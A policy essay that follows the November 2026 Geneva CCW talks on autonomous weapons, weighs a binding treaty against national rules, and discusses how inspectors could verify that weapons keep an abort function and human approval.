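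Russia says that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States prefers voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol, a treaty attached to the CCW. They wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower timetable of 15 days a year and a draft by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

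### The November 2026 Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the experts' report. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol. By the final night, the "protocol" had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and the text no longer contained them by half past three.

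The conference ended on 21 November. It gave the expert group a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward", while Løvold considers it a non-committal process. The previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group now has to produce the complete text of an instrument, which is some progress. But Løvold's judgment seems closer to the truth, because either the United States or Russia can still prevent that text from becoming binding.

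The widely quoted figure of 98 states in favour of a treaty needs qualifying. It comes from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, and JURIST describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. Being open to talks is a weaker commitment than supporting a treaty. Other counts measure different things:

- Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted states that accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations.
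- Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising the *Guardian*, reported that more than 100 states were pushing for a new law.
- On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution, which Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls.

All of these suggest that a majority of CCW parties would accept negotiations, but none is a count of states ready to sign a particular treaty. Under the consensus rule, a single objection can block negotiations even if a majority supports them.

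### Binding rules or national policy

The strongest argument for national policy is that it can be more detailed than a treaty. A defence ministry can set a test requirement for a particular munition, revise it when the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and send inspectors with security clearance to check the results. A treaty can't do this, and one that needs Russian and American consent may end up as weak as the September text. International humanitarian law already binds the armed forces.

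The United States may soon rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, and a government at war will be under strong pressure to relax its policy. National rules also don't protect civilians from another country's weapons. A treaty would set a shared standard and make it harder for each government to argue that it must drop a safeguard because its rivals have none.

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as others did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That ban changed the practice of many armed forces, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, during Russia's war in Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers would face the same risk of members leaving, but it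 could still influence which weapons its members buy and export.

It makes sense to put a few stable requirements in a treaty, such as a working abort function, attack permissions that expire, and limits on targets, area and time. National rules can then settle thresholds, staffing and test methods, which change too quickly to negotiate by treaty.

### Checking that an override exists

States could cheat on any binding rule. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell by looking at a drone whether it needs human approval. A state could also demonstrate an abort command and later remove it with a software update.

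Inspectors could still run some checks, such as choosing munitions at random and ordering each to break off an approach to a dummy target. Suppose a state has 1,000 munitions and 100 of them lack a working abort. Testing 30 at random would find at least one of these about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 10 lacked it, the chance would fall to about 26%, so the method could expose a general policy of cheating but would often miss a few exceptions.

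To guard against later changes, the state could deposit the hash of the tested software. At the next visit, inspectors would compare it with the hash of the software in the weapons, without seeing the source code. They would need their own trusted way of reading the software, because a weapon could be programmed to report the expected hash. The comparison also can't show what software the weapons run between visits, when a state might install a different version for a war.

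Training is harder to verify. A certificate or lesson plan shows only that a procedure exists on paper. Inspectors would learn more by giving randomly chosen crews an unfamiliar exercise with planted errors and measuring how many wrong attacks the crews stopped. Even then, a state could pass the test with two munitions per operator and assign each operator 18 in war. To check how developers trained the software itself, inspectors would need to see data that most armed forces regard as secret.

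States have shown little willingness to accept such inspections. Before the experts adopted their report, Turkey said for the record that the text did not require anyone to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey also understood the references to control and human judgment as not requiring constant direct human control. Both statements were consistent with joining the consensus.

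Weak verification is a less serious problem for rules that governments have their own reasons to follow. A commander usually wants a weapon that stays in its area and obeys an abort order, because one that doesn't may attack friendly troops. Governments have much more to gain by secretly dropping human approval or letting weapons attack after the link fails, since jamming could otherwise prevent an attack. Rules against doing so would also be the hardest for an inspector to check in peacetime, because a state can comply until the war begins and then change a setting.
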